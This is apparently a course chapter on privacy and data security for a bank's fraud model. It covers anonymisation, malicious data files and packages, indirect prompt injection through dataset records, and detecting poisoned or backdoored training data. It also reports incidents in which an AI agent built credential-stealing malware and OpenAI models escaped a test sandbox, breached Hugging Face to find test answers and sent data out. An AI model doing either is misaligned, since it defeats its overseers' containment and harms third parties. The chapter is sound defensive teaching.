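Removing names and account numbers leaves details that can identify people when combined. *Personal data management in AI systems in practice*, a course chapter, calls these details quasi-identifiers and gives birth date, gender and postcode as examples.

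Suppose 5,000 people live in one postcode area, with ages spread evenly over 80 years and equal numbers of men and women. There are 80 × 365 × 2 = 58,400 possible combinations of birth date and sex, far more than there are residents. The chance that a particular resident shares a combination with nobody else is:

(1 − 1/58,400)^4,999 ≈ 92%

If a neighbour knows a resident's birthday and finds a matching row in the bank's "nameless" data, the row very probably belongs to that resident. The neighbour can then read the resident's spending. Making the birth date less precise helps considerably:

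| Birth information kept, along with postcode area and sex | Possible combinations | Average residents per combination |
|---|---|---|
| Full date | 58,400 | 0.09 |
| Month and year | 1,920 | 2.6 |
| Year | 160 | 31 |
| Ten-year band | 16 | 313 |

These are averages, so a 97-year-old man may still be the only one in his area. A dataset is k-anonymous if every combination of quasi-identifiers that appears in it belongs to at least k people. The bank could merge age bands or delete rare rows until it reached a chosen k. Even then, if everyone with the same combination had been a victim of fraud, an outsider who knew that someone was in that group would learn that this person had been a victim.

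Pseudonymisation replaces an identifier with a token and keeps the link between them elsewhere, but the payments themselves can also identify a customer. Somebody who knows where and when a colleague bought lunch on four days could look for the one card token with all four payments.

| Method | What it does | What it fails to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Removing names | Deletes names, card numbers and other direct identifiers | Matching the remaining details with another dataset |
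| Pseudonymisation | Replaces each identifier with a consistent token | Identification through payment patterns, or by anyone who obtains the link between tokens and customers |
| Anonymisation | Removes or blurs enough detail that nobody can reasonably identify a person | Identification through outside data that the organisation did not foresee |
| Synthetic data | Generates artificial records that follow the patterns in the real ones | Close copies of unusual customers, and poisoned patterns carried over from the original data |
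| Differential privacy | Adds random noise so that one person's data has little effect on a result | Theft of the original data, and conclusions about people drawn from general patterns |

The distinction between pseudonymous and anonymous data also matters in privacy law. Payment records are the hardest to anonymise, because blurring them enough to hide every customer may remove the patterns that reveal fraud.

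Synthetic records can sometimes be traced back to real individuals, although *Personal data management in AI systems in practice* states that nobody can do this. Software that fits the original data too closely can reproduce an unusual customer's record almost exactly, so the bank should compare synthetic records with real ones before sharing them.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy gives a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can affect a result. Let M be a procedure that includes some randomness, such as publishing a count with noise added. M is differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one person's data, and for any set S of possible results:

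Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Pr means probability. Smaller values of ε (epsilon) protect people better. The number δ (delta) is a small allowance for cases that exceed the main limit, and it can be zero.

Suppose the bank publishes the number of fraud victims in a village, and the count rises from 12 to 13 when one customer's data is added. Anyone who knows whose data was added learns that this customer was a victim. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, the bank could add random noise that moves the count up or down by 1 on average. Any published result would be at most e ≈ 2.7 times as likely with the customer's data as without it, so it would be only weak evidence about the customer. At ε = 0.1, the factor is about 1.1. At ε = 10, it is about 22,000, so the guarantee is very weak.

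Repeated releases weaken the protection, because someone can average many noisy answers to the same question. Ten releases at ε = 0.1 have a combined ε of up to 1. The bank therefore has to set a maximum combined ε in advance, called a privacy budget, and stop releasing results when it reaches that limit.

To train a model this way, the software limits how far each example can move the parameters and adds noise to every adjustment. This makes it harder to work out whether a particular record was in the training data, an attack called membership inference. The NSA warns that the method can also make the model less accurate. Fraud detection may suffer more than most tasks because frauds are rare and noise can easily hide a rare pattern.

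The bank also has to decide whether the guarantee covers each payment or each customer. If ε is 0.1 for each payment and a customer has made 60 payments, the combined ε for that customer can reach 6, so including their data could change the probability of a given result by a factor of up to about 400.

### Credentials and personal records in training data

Training data can contain working passwords and access keys, especially if it includes web pages, program code or support messages. *Research finds 12,000 'Live' API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data* (Leon, 2025) scanned the December 2024 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training. The archive's 400 terabytes contained 11,908 different passwords and keys that still worked. They appeared on 2.76 million pages, about 0.1% of the total, and one key appeared 57,029 times.

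Despite the title, Leon scanned the public archive, not the dataset that the Chinese company DeepSeek used, which may have been filtered. The scan also doesn't show that any model repeated a key.

Language models can, however, reproduce training text word for word. In 2023, Nasr and colleagues recovered more than 10,000 passages from ChatGPT for about $200. In January 2026, Ahmed and colleagues reported extracting nearly all of a Harry Potter novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a commercial model, after bypassing its safeguards. Famous novels are easier to extract because a large crawl contains many copies of their text, and models memorise repeated text more readily. A customer record that appears once is probably much harder to extract. But Leon found that 63% of the credentials were on more than one page, so many of them would not have that protection.

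Data scientists should remove credentials and personal records before training because nobody can reliably delete a single fact from a trained model. A team that finds a working key should revoke it first, then remove it from the data. LiteLLM's experience showed that deleting the text alone is not enough.

At the bank, the greatest risk is in free text, such as investigators' notes and customers' messages. Software can find card numbers fairly reliably because they have a fixed format and a check digit. Names and descriptions are harder to find. A note about "the dentist opposite the station" identifies someone without containing a name or number. If the fraud model doesn't need the notes, the bank should leave them out.

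A fraud classifier's model file can reveal training data, even though the classifier doesn't generate text. Nearest-neighbour models, for example, classify a payment by comparing it with stored training examples, so the file may contain customers' actual payment records. The bank should protect such a file as strictly as the records themselves.

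## How can opening a dataset put a computer and its credentials at risk?

Some data files can run code when someone opens them, and that code has the same access as the person who opened the file. A file with no code in it can still exploit a flaw in the software that reads it, and an AI assistant reading the data may treat a sentence in a record as an instruction. Checking the source first makes a malicious file less likely, but someone still has to open the data to see what it contains.

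### Files that run code

Python programmers often save a table or a trained model with pickle, a built-in tool that serialises objects (turns them into a file). A pickle file stores steps for rebuilding the object, and a step can call almost any function on the computer. If an attacker adds a step that starts a program, Python runs the program while loading the file, before the data scientist has seen any of the data.

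No option in Python's standard loader makes an untrusted pickle file safe to load. The bank should refuse such files from outside and ask for CSV (plain text with commas between the values) or Parquet (a compact format for large tables). Files from NumPy, a library for numerical arrays, can also contain pickled objects, but NumPy loads them only if the user sets `allow_pickle` to true. Saved models carry the same risk. Cesarano and Monperrus cite the February 2024 discovery of about 100 models on Hugging Face that ran malicious code on any machine that loaded them.

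Some datasets come with a loading script, a Python program that downloads and arranges the files. Hugging Face's `datasets` library used to run these scripts on the user's computer, but version 4.0.0 stopped supporting them. Before that, Hugging Face's hub had switched off its online preview for datasets with scripts because "some people were abusing it", according to a reply in the forum thread *Dataset repo requires arbitrary Python code execution*.

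That change also stopped some popular datasets from loading. In *Cannot load Conll2003*, another forum thread, a user with this problem was advised to use a converted copy or go back to version 3.6.0 or earlier. Going back restores the old risk, so the converted copy is the better choice. However, the copy comes from a different account, and the team has to check that publisher too.

Models on the hub can still run their own code if the user turns on `trust_remote_code`. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises a case that the security company JFrog investigated in November. An AI agent uploaded a fake Llama model that stole credentials from anyone who loaded it with the setting on. The hub showed no warning for a second upload, although it contained no model parameters. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories involved, and JFrog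 found no real victims. Data scientists should leave the setting off unless somebody has read the code.

Spreadsheets can contain macros, which are small programs, and formulas that contact outside servers and can send them the contents of other cells. Excel normally opens downloaded workbooks in Protected View, which keeps this content inactive until the user enables editing. A CSV file can't hold macros, but a spreadsheet program may still calculate any text in it that looks like a formula. Reading the file with pandas, Python's usual library for tables, avoids this because pandas doesn't calculate formulas.

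Opening a notebook in Jupyter, a widely used notebook program, doesn't run its code. Its saved results can include scripts that run in the browser, but Jupyter blocks them until the user runs the notebook or marks it as trusted. Data scientists should read the code in an unfamiliar notebook before they run or trust it.

### Flaws in the software that reads files

In April 2025, *CVE-2025-30065* (Wu, 2025) announced a serious flaw in the Apache Software Foundation's Java software for Parquet files. The flaw was in parquet-avro, a module that reads the description of a table's columns from the file. A malicious description could make the module run the attacker's code. All versions up to 1.15.0 were vulnerable.

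Version 1.15.1 limited which Java packages a file could use, but its default list still allowed attacks. Apache fixed this in version 1.15.2. According to Apache's second advisory, the attack works only if a program deliberately uses the module's "specific" or "reflect" models, which match each row to a particular Java class. Programs that use the "generic" model are not affected.

The bank's data scientist would probably have been unaffected, because pandas in Python normally reads Parquet files with PyArrow, which is separate software. PyArrow also had a code-execution flaw, which its developers fixed in 2023. A Java job that the data engineer had built might have been vulnerable. When a security notice names a file format, the team should find out which component has the flaw, which versions are affected, and how its own programs use that component.

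A Parquet file can also expose a credential without running any code. To open an encrypted file, a program may have to request the key from a key service. In versions 1.12 to 1.18 of Apache's Java software, the file can supply that service's address. If the organisation's own connection code doesn't check the address, the program can send its access token to an attacker. In September 2026, Apache advised users to set the address in their own application, and it expected version 1.19 to ignore addresses from files by default.

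Hugging Face suffered a much larger breach through a dataset in July 2026. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that a malicious dataset ran code on a machine that processes uploads. The intruder then collected credentials and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. Forlini (2026) explained in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that the intruder was a group of OpenAI models looking for the answers to a security test.

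Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the company's later and more detailed timeline. The dataset used a feature of HDF5, a format for large numerical arrays, that lets a file take its contents from elsewhere on the same machine. When the hub's software read the dataset, it returned the machine's own files, including secrets and access tokens. A second flaw, in the handling of dataset configurations, let the intruder run code. (The first disclosure had named a remote-code loader instead of the HDF5 feature.)

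The HDF5 step exposed credentials on the hub's machine by reading data, without running any code there. The attack hit the hub's servers, and the company found no sign of changes to public models or datasets. But an analyst's computer usually holds credentials too, and software there that follows such references could expose them in the same way if the results go back to the attacker.

### Why notebooks are a weak point

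The bank's data scientist opened the merchant sample, an untrusted file, in a notebook on a laptop that held almost everything an attacker would want.

A notebook keeps its variables in memory between steps, so if a data scientist loads a database password, any package they import later in the same session can read it. Notebooks also tend to connect directly to production data.

A notebook file also stores the output of its code. Displaying the first five rows of the payments table saves them in the file, and anyone who receives it can read them without access to the database. Deleting the rows later may not fully remove them, because a shared code repository keeps earlier versions of the file.

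Installing a package takes one line in a notebook, so a data scientist who needs a new chart can easily add unreviewed software to a machine that holds customer data.

Jupyter is also a small web server that runs whatever code an authorised user sends it. By default, it accepts connections only from the same computer and requires a token. People sometimes loosen these settings to work remotely, which may let a stranger run commands. *Exploring the Jupyter Ecosystem* (2025) attributes the first ransomware attack on Jupyter Notebook, in 2022, to misconfigured security settings. Secure settings don't protect against flaws in the program itself, so notebook software also needs prompt updates. For example, attackers have exploited a flaw that affects versions of Marimo, a newer notebook program, before 0.23.0.

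### Packages that steal credentials

PyTorch Lightning is a library that handles the routine parts of training a model, so most people who install it build models. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-508* (2026) includes a 30 April notice from the maintainers that one or more released versions contained malicious code, which appeared to harvest credentials.

The malicious LiteLLM release of early 2026 took cloud credentials and the keys that people use to log in to servers. It was the real package under its real name, so checking for misspelled imitations would not have helped. The same thing happened to Microsoft's Agent Framework in November. *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that attackers published two versions within about half an hour on PyPI, the public index that most Python users install from.

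Extensions for code editors have similar access. Microsoft's *Inside a malicious Claude Code-branded extension and its persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) describes one that used the name of Anthropic's coding assistant and gave attackers lasting remote access.

The main defence is pinning, which means fixing the exact version and hash of every package so that the installer rejects anything else. Pinning has to cover the packages that other packages bring in. Cesarano and Monperrus studied 48 open-source projects commonly used to build AI systems and found that the projects' 4,664 direct dependencies led to 11,508 packages, which is too many for anyone to review by hand.

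Pinning offers no protection if the pinned version is malicious. Waiting a week before adopting a new release would have avoided both LiteLLM attacks, in early 2026 and in October, because each malicious version was available only for hours. Urgent security fixes need an exception, which a second person should approve.

### Instructions hidden in the data

Data scientists increasingly ask AI assistants to summarise a dataset, write queries or look for anomalies. The language model behind the assistant receives the request and the data in the same text input, and it can't reliably distinguish instructions from data. An attacker can therefore put an instruction in a record, and an assistant that reads the record may follow it. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

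*Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025) compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which text entered into a form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by marking special characters, because a database follows strict rules about what counts as a command, but language models have no such rules. In the paper's example, an assistant meant to summarise products reads a malicious description and deletes the table.

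Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Data Agents Under Attack*, point out that an attacker can hide instructions to an AI assistant in column comments or metadata, which people seldom look at, as well as in the rows. They tried 14 attack techniques on six AI data analysis systems, including the commercial services Databricks Genie and BigQuery, and found substantial vulnerabilities. They also warn that if an assistant connects through a shared account with more access than the user has, a hidden instruction can make it retrieve data that the user could not open.

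*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) measured how often such instructions work when hidden in documents for industrial tasks such as customs classification and quality inspection. Of 3,000 attempts, 1,953 (65.1%) succeeded. Attempts to falsify the result succeeded most often, from 74% to 97% of the time depending on the task. Attempts to extract data succeeded 61% to 71% of the time. These figures don't give the risk for any particular assistant at the bank, because they are averages over several models and attack methods, and the inputs were documents rather than tables.

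Models also differ in how easily they follow hidden instructions. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition that produced more than 8,000 successful attacks across 13 models, though that count is little guide to how often attacks work without the number of attempts. The researchers released 95 attacks that had worked on Qwen, an open model, but on none of the closed commercial models.

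In *AI in Excel and Google Sheets*, by the security company PromptArmor, an instruction in an imported dataset makes Claude for Excel insert a formula that sends a confidential financial model to an outside server. PromptArmor's *Ramp's Sheets AI Exfiltrates Financials* reports that a similar attack worked on a spreadsheet assistant from the finance company Ramp, which fixed the weakness in March 2026. PromptArmor also attacked ChatGPT for Google Sheets, using an instruction hidden in white text. The attack succeeded even though the user had switched off automatic edits, so an approval setting inside the assistant is not a dependable barrier.

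Some hidden instructions will probably get through, so the bank should limit what the assistant can do. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* proposes controlling the flow of data so that unchecked text never reaches the model. That is hard to apply to exploratory analysis, which requires reading unfamiliar data, but the bank can still separate that data from anything valuable. An assistant that examines the merchant file should have read access to that file alone, no access to payments, and no connection except to the service that runs the model. If the bank runs the model on the isolated machine, the assistant needs no outside connection.

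The separation is harder to maintain once the team joins the merchant file to customers' payments. The simplest solution is to drop free-text columns before the join. If the fraud model needs the merchants' descriptions, an assistant with access to nothing else can use them to assign each merchant a trade from a fixed list. Ordinary software then rejects any answer that isn't on the list. A malicious description might still lead the assistant to choose the wrong trade, but it can't pass an instruction to the assistant that works with payments.

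These measures do not stop an assistant from giving a false answer about data it is allowed to read. For any figure that affects a decision, the data scientist should ask the assistant for code that calculates it, then read the code and run it on the isolated machine.

### A safe first look

The safe way to open a dataset for the first time is to assume the file is hostile and open it where there is little to steal or damage. The times below are rough estimates for a routine dataset, after a security engineer has spent a day or two building a reusable template.

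| Step | What to do | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated machine | Start a temporary virtual machine from the template and delete it afterwards | 5–10 minutes |
| No credentials | Keep passwords, access keys, browser logins and cloud permissions off the machine | None |
| Pinned packages | Install approved versions before the data arrives | None, or a day if someone has to review a new package |
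| No outbound network | Block every outgoing connection before opening the file | A minute |
| Read-only copy | Attach the data so that nothing on the machine can change it | A minute or two |
| Plain format | Convert the data to CSV or Parquet, drop unneeded columns and pass on only the new file | 5–30 minutes |
| Clear outputs | Remove saved results from the notebook before sharing it | A minute |

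Keeping credentials off the machine matters most. The malicious packages described above were mainly designed to steal credentials, and at Hugging Face an attacker used stolen credentials to spread from one machine to several clusters. Rapid7, a security company, recommends that machines processing data have no broad access to cloud credentials. On a rented cloud machine, any program may be able to get temporary credentials from the provider through an internal address, even after key files have been deleted. The security engineer should therefore give the machine no cloud permissions and block that address.

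Blocking the network comes next, because an attacker can do little with stolen data that can't leave the computer. Allowing connections to a few trusted destinations protects much less than blocking them all. The OpenAI models escaped from their own test environment through a server for downloading packages, one of the few connections they had. They later sent data out of Hugging Face through the hub's own datasets. The table therefore puts installing packages before blocking the network.

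The third protection is an isolated machine. It protects the laptop's files and limits the damage if hostile code can't reach credentials or the internet. A virtual machine is safer than a container, a lighter form of isolation that shares the core of the operating system with other programs.

Converting a dataset to a plain format removes macros, scripts and pickled objects, but leaves false records and any text meant for an AI assistant. The conversion should happen on the isolated machine because the converter has to open the original file.

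For most datasets, the whole procedure adds 15 to 45 minutes. Even that delay may tempt a busy data scientist to open the file on a laptop for a quick look. The bank can reduce the temptation by letting data scientists start the template themselves, without waiting for a security engineer.

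## Can exploration and cleaning find poisoned records?

Exploration and cleaning can find crude poisoning, such as hundreds of near-identical records or a batch of false labels from one account. These steps often miss poisoned records that look ordinary individually, and no method tested so far reliably finds such records when they make up a tiny share of a large dataset. The simple checks are still worth doing because they take an hour or two and also find accidental errors.

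### What plots and counts reveal

A data scientist would normally plot the number of records and the share with each label, by date and by source. A jump on one day may mean that somebody edited the data in bulk, or only that engineers changed a system.

Suppose ten investigators at the bank each handle 400 suspicious payments a month and usually confirm fraud in about 120 of them. Chance would move that number up or down by about 9 (one standard deviation). If one investigator falsely clears 50 frauds, their total drops to about 70, which is more than five standard deviations below normal and easy to see on a chart. If an intruder spreads the same 50 false labels over all ten investigators, each total drops by only 5, which is within normal monthly variation.

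Near-duplicates are another warning sign. Poisoned records usually share a pattern for the model to learn, and an attacker may produce them from a template. The data scientist can group records that differ in only one or two fields and inspect the largest groups first, particularly those from new accounts.

Counting how often each word, code or amount appears with each label can expose a rare trigger. In a chatbot's training data, a strange string that appears in 80 requests, all with the same kind of answer, should be investigated. Counting works less well for fraud data. If one payment in 500 is fraudulent, 80 payments for the same amount would normally include no frauds, so an absence of fraud labels is not a sign of poisoning. The bank would need about 1,500 payments for that amount before the chance of seeing no frauds fell to 5%. Counting also fails when the trigger is common, like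 the ordinary file paths in the agent experiments.

Reading the records one by one may not help much either. In an experiment cited in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (Le, Le-Cong and colleagues, 2025), people recognised only 4.45% of the poisoned examples in a dataset of program code.

### Spectral signatures

Some methods examine how a trained model represents the records. A neural network turns each record into a list of numbers, called its learned representation, before producing an answer. If the network has learned a trigger, records that contain it may have representations unlike those of other records with the same label.

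Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, proposed a way to find this difference:

1. Train a model on the suspect data.
2. Take all the records with one label and extract their representations.
3. Centre the representations by subtracting their average from each.
4. Find the main direction of variation, along which the centred representations are most spread out.
5. Score each record by its squared projection, which is the square of its distance from the average along that direction.
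6. Inspect the records with the highest scores, then repeat the process for the other labels.

If R is a record's representation, R̄ is the average and v is the main direction (a vector of length 1), then:

score = ((R − R̄) · v)²

Real representations contain hundreds of numbers or more, but two are enough for an example. Here are five payments labelled "legitimate", the last of them poisoned:

| Payment | Representation | After subtracting the average (4, 3) | Score |
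|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 4) | (−1, 1) | 1 |
| B | (2, 1) | (−2, −2) | 4 |
| C | (2, 3) | (−2, 0) | 4 |
| D | (1, 4) | (−3, 1) | 9 |
| E (poisoned) | (12, 3) | (8, 0) | 64 |

The first number varies far more than the second, so the main direction is (1, 0) and each score is the square of the first centred number. Payment E's score clearly stands out from the others.

Tran and colleagues deleted the highest-scoring records instead of inspecting them, then retrained the model. They deleted 1.5 times as many records as they thought could be poisoned. They tested this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs with 5,000 training images per label, after adding 250 or 500 poisoned images. In most runs, the method removed all or all but a few of the poisoned images. In one run it left 57 of the 250, but retraining still reduced the backdoor's success rate from 74.2% to 2%.

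They also proved when the method should work. Let ε be the poisoned share of the records with a given label, and let σ² be an upper limit on the variance within the clean group and within the poisoned group, in any direction. The scores largely separate the two groups if the squared distance between the groups' averages is at least:

6σ² / ε

The formula shows why rare poison is much harder to find. The averages have to be about 11σ apart with 5% poison, and about 490σ apart with 250 poisoned records among 10 million. The method can succeed with less separation than this, and the researchers describe the constant 6 as somewhat arbitrary.

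Attackers soon found ways to evade spectral signatures. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), the poisoned images closely resembled clean ones in the model's representation. The method found none of them in most tests, even though the researchers specified which label to examine.

The cleaning settings also matter a good deal. Le and colleagues tried 28 combinations of settings against nine attacks on a model that describes program code. In two thirds of cases, the usual settings were not the best, and the best ones reduced the attack success rate by a further 41.67 percentage points on average. One attack still worked every time after cleaning with the usual settings but only 4.29% of the time with better ones. However, no combination was best against every attack, and a team that doesn't know the trigger can't measure which combination has worked.

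In the same experiments, the share of poisoned records removed poorly predicted whether the attack would still work. This would be expected if an attack's success depends mainly on how many poisoned records remain.

### Clustering and rule-based scanning

Activation clustering also starts from the model's internal numbers. It compresses them and uses the result to sort the records into two groups. The aim is to collect the poisoned records in one group, but the method always produces two groups, even when no records are poisoned.

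*Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (Improta, 2025) compared both methods with static analysis, which scans code for known security weaknesses. The poisoned examples had accurate descriptions and working code, but the code contained a security flaw and there was no trigger. The table shows the best F1 score for each method across three models. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged records that are poisoned) with recall (the share of poisoned records that are flagged), and a perfect score is 1.

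| Method | Best F1 with 20% of the data poisoned | Share of records flagged when none were poisoned |
|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 0.34 | 10% |
| Activation clustering | 0.40 | 1% to 61%, depending on the model and settings |
| Static analysis | 0.70 | 8% |

Static analysis probably did best because it looked for the harm itself rather than for statistical anomalies. Even so, when 60 of the 1,200 training examples were poisoned, it found 35 of them and wrongly flagged 80 clean ones. The bank's closest equivalent would be a rule written by someone who knows fraud, such as "no payment that a customer later disputed should have the label 'legitimate' unless an investigator recorded a reason".

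### Measuring a record's effect

A team can also test how records affect the model, most directly by training one model with a batch of records and another without it, then rejecting the batch if it makes the model worse. This is practical for a handful of sources or deliveries but not for millions of individual records. It also misses most backdoors, which barely affect ordinary test scores.

Influence functions avoid retraining the model. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) explains that they approximate how much including or leaving out one training example changes the model's output. A poisoned record that strongly affects the model should therefore have a high score. But the score depends on which outputs the team examines, so it may miss a backdoor if none of them involve the trigger.

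In *Detect, Unlearn, Restore*, Thota and Nilizadeh (2026) used influence estimates to find poisoned examples for models that summarise documents. They selected the 20% of examples with the highest influence, then checked those for signs of poisoning, such as a summary that contradicted its document. With 10% of the data poisoned, precision was 86–96% and reported recall was 84–94%, depending on the model and type of attack.

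The recall figures look too high. For one model and attack, the top 20% of examples kept by the first check included only 86% of the poisoned ones, yet the reported recall after the second check was 93%. The second check can't recover examples that the first one discarded. Perhaps the researchers counted only the poisoned examples that reached the second check, in which case the two checks together found about 80% of all the poisoned examples.

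The test conditions were also favourable, because the researchers designed the second check around the attacks they were testing and had 1,000 clean documents with which to measure influence. When they simulated an attacker who spread the poison evenly across high-, medium- and low-influence examples, average recall fell from 90.4% to 73.8%.

### Review by language models

A language model can read far more records than a person can, and it is good at spotting obvious poison. Draganov and colleagues gave a reviewing model a dataset poisoned with a conspicuous trigger word. Without being told about the attack, the model flagged every poisoned example, along with 6% of the clean ones. On datasets that secretly passed on a preference for a person, country or religion, the same kind of review flagged at most 1.2% of the poisoned examples. Giving the model a full description of the attack raised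 this only to between 1.4% and 5.8%.

Spectral signatures and activation clustering also failed on those datasets, but the test was unfair because nearly all of the datasets contained only poisoned examples. There was no clean majority for the poisoned examples to stand out from.

*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) provides a better test of a mixed dataset. It hid 100 poisoned examples among 5,040 clean mathematics examples, then tried to find them with three anomaly detectors and a reviewing model. Most configurations found none of the poisoned examples, and the best had an F1 score of 0.378. The poisoned examples were well-written answers to relevant questions, so a reviewer had little reason to flag them.

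A reviewing model needs the same isolation as any other AI assistant that reads untrusted data.

### What a 1% false-alarm rate means

Suppose a dataset contains 10 million records, 250 of them poisoned, and a detector catches 90% of the poisoned records and wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones. These rates would be much better than most of the results above.

| | Poisoned | Clean |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 225 | About 100,000 |
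| Not flagged | 25 | About 9,900,000 |

Only about one flagged record in 445 is poisoned. At a minute each, checking all the flagged records would take one person about 1,670 hours, or most of a working year.

The team could instead delete every flagged record. It would lose only 1% of the data, and the 25 poisoned records left might be too few for the attack to work. In the GPT-3.5 experiments, for instance, attackers needed at least 50. But 20 were enough in one fine-tuning test with a high learning rate. An attacker who expected this detector could also plant 2,500 records so that 250 went undetected.

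Whether the deletion is acceptable depends mostly on which clean records are deleted along with the poisoned ones. Detectors that look for unusual records are more likely to wrongly flag clean records that are rare. If one payment in 500 is fraudulent, 10 million payments include 20,000 frauds. Because fraud is unusual, the detector might flag 30% of those. The bank would then delete 6,000 genuine examples of fraud that the model needs to learn from, while losing only about 1% of its records overall. The bank could also delete most of the records of honest customers with uncommon habits, such as night-shift workers or people who send money abroad, which would make the model less reliable for them.

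Before deleting flagged records, the data scientist should compare them with the full dataset by label, region and type of customer. If one group would lose far more than its share of records, someone should review that group by hand.

A second check can shorten the list. If it had the same error rates as the first and made its mistakes independently, about 1,200 records would fail both checks, and about 200 of those would be poisoned. That is a manageable number to review, although requiring records to fail both checks would miss about 50 poisoned records instead of 25. But two detectors that both look for unusual records will often make the same mistakes, so it is better to combine different kinds of evidence, such as an outlier score and a recent change in the source.

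Reviewers should also group flagged records by shared merchant, device or phrase, because a hundred flagged payments from the same device are much more informative than a hundred unrelated ones.

### How preparation adds or removes risk

Having several people label each record makes it harder for one dishonest labeller to plant false labels. Suppose three people label each payment and the majority decides. If one of them always lies and the other two are each right 95% of the time, independently, the majority is wrong whenever at least one honest labeller makes a mistake:

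1 − 0.95² ≈ 10%

If the dishonest labeller worked alone, every label would be wrong. Three labels cost three times as much as one, so the bank might collect three only for the merchants and types of payment that matter most. It should keep the individual votes, because a labeller who is often outvoted may be dishonest, or may be the only one who understands an unusual kind of fraud. Comparing labels does not help against clean-label poisoning, where the labels are correct.

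Deduplication removes repeated records, which reduces the number of poisoned examples if an attacker has relied on copies. It can also remove genuine records. Two identical payments may be two real purchases of coffee, so the bank should remove only records with the same transaction number. The rule for choosing which near-duplicate to keep also matters. If the software always keeps the newest, an attacker can submit a slightly altered copy of a genuine record with a false label, and the software will delete the genuine one.

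Filtering removes records that fail a rule, such as a minimum text length or quality score. A filter that removes clean records but misses poisoned ones increases the poisoned share of the dataset. Filters can also discard dialects, minority languages and rare cases, for the same reason that outlier detectors do. The data scientist should count the records each filter removes from each source and read a sample of them.

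Augmentation enlarges a dataset with altered copies of existing records, such as cropped photographs. Cropping may remove a trigger from the corner of an image, but most augmentation copies the poison too. If the bank makes ten copies of each fraud to give the model enough examples, 20 payments falsely labelled as fraud produce 200 copies with the same false label. The team should therefore check labels before augmentation and link every copy to its original, so that it can delete a bad record and its copies together.

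### A test set from a trusted source

A team that splits one poisoned dataset into training and test data may end up preferring the poisoned model. Le and colleagues showed this with a model that writes short descriptions of program code. They scored it by how closely its descriptions matched the reference answers:

| Model | Score on a poisoned test set | Score on a clean test set |
|---|---|---|
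| Trained on clean data | 17.69 | 17.69 |
| Trained with 1% poison | 19.50 | 18.69 |
| Trained with 10% poison | 26.08 | 17.55 |

In the simplest of the three attacks, 10% poison appeared to improve the model by nearly half on the poisoned test set but made almost no difference on the clean one. The researchers give a single score for the clean model.

The test set should therefore come from a separate, trusted source. The bank could use a random sample of past payments that two senior investigators have re-examined using the original evidence, without seeing the existing labels. The people who prepare the training data should not have permission to edit this set, and the test software should check the set's hash before each use. The team should also remove near-copies of test cases from the training data, or the model may score well by memorizing them.

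If a model scores much higher on data held back from the training set than on the trusted set, the training data may be poisoned, or the bank's customers may have changed their habits. In the table, the difference is large with 10% poison but less than one point with 1%, so a small difference doesn't rule out poisoning. Even a trusted test set will miss most backdoors.

### Testing the trained model

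Because poisoned records are hard to find in the data, researchers have also looked for signs of them in the finished model. This was the main purpose of TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme that started in 2020. Finding poisoned records in a dataset was largely outside its scope, so its results provide little evidence about data cleaning.

In the programme's final report, Reese and colleagues describe two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the model's parameters, and is fast but much less effective on large, complex models. Trigger inversion works backwards to find an input that sets off the hidden behaviour. It was arguably the more successful approach in the programme's tests, but it needs a lot of computing power. Large language models have so many possible triggers that Reese and colleagues consider traditional detection methods obsolete and computationally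 infeasible for them.

False alarms were a persistent problem, partly because clean models can develop similar weaknesses on their own. A model that has mostly seen cows on grass may learn to rely on the grass, and an attacker could exploit that shortcut much like a planted trigger. Detectors also tended to be specific to the models they were developed on, so a method that worked on image models often needed substantial changes to work on language models.

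One of the programme's experiments tested detectors on backdoors that worked less reliably than usual. On models that answer questions about a text, most detectors did almost as well as they had on more reliable backdoors. On large language models, the four best detectors had perfect scores when the backdoors worked more than 95% of the time. Their results varied widely on 12 models with weaker backdoors, and the worst of the four did little better than guessing. Twelve models are too few for precise conclusions, but the result suggests that a perfect score on strong backdoors may not carry over to weaker ones.

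More recent methods compare a model with its earlier version. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026), which its developers tested on 216 poisoned models, first finds the tasks on which fine-tuning has changed the model most. It then looks for content that keeps appearing in the new model's answers but not in the old one's. This could help a data scientist decide which training records to examine first.

*CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) compares models' internal states instead of their written answers. When 1% of the fine-tuning data was poisoned, it almost always ranked contaminated models above clean ones. Harmful behaviour did not appear in the written answers until more than 7.5% of the data was poisoned, so a tester who read only the answers would have missed poisoning at lower levels.

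Questioning the model can also help. When Draganov and colleagues asked their poisoned models about their preferences, another model flagged a problem in every case. But it also flagged a clean model 30% of the time, and questioning worked much less well when the preference appeared only with a trigger.

All of these tests can show that a model is suspect, but they don't identify which records to remove, and repairing the model is a separate problem.

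### Training on partitions and voting

A team can limit how much any one record affects the result instead of trying to find the poisoned ones. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training data into partitions and trains one model on each. A hash of each record determines its partition, so changing one record leaves the others where they were. To classify a new case, the method takes the most common prediction among the models.

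An added or deleted record affects only one partition, so it can change at most one vote. Suppose the bank trains 101 models, and 90 classify a payment as legitimate while 11 classify it as fraud. The gap is 79 votes. Each switched vote reduces the gap by 2, so 39 added or deleted records can't change the answer.

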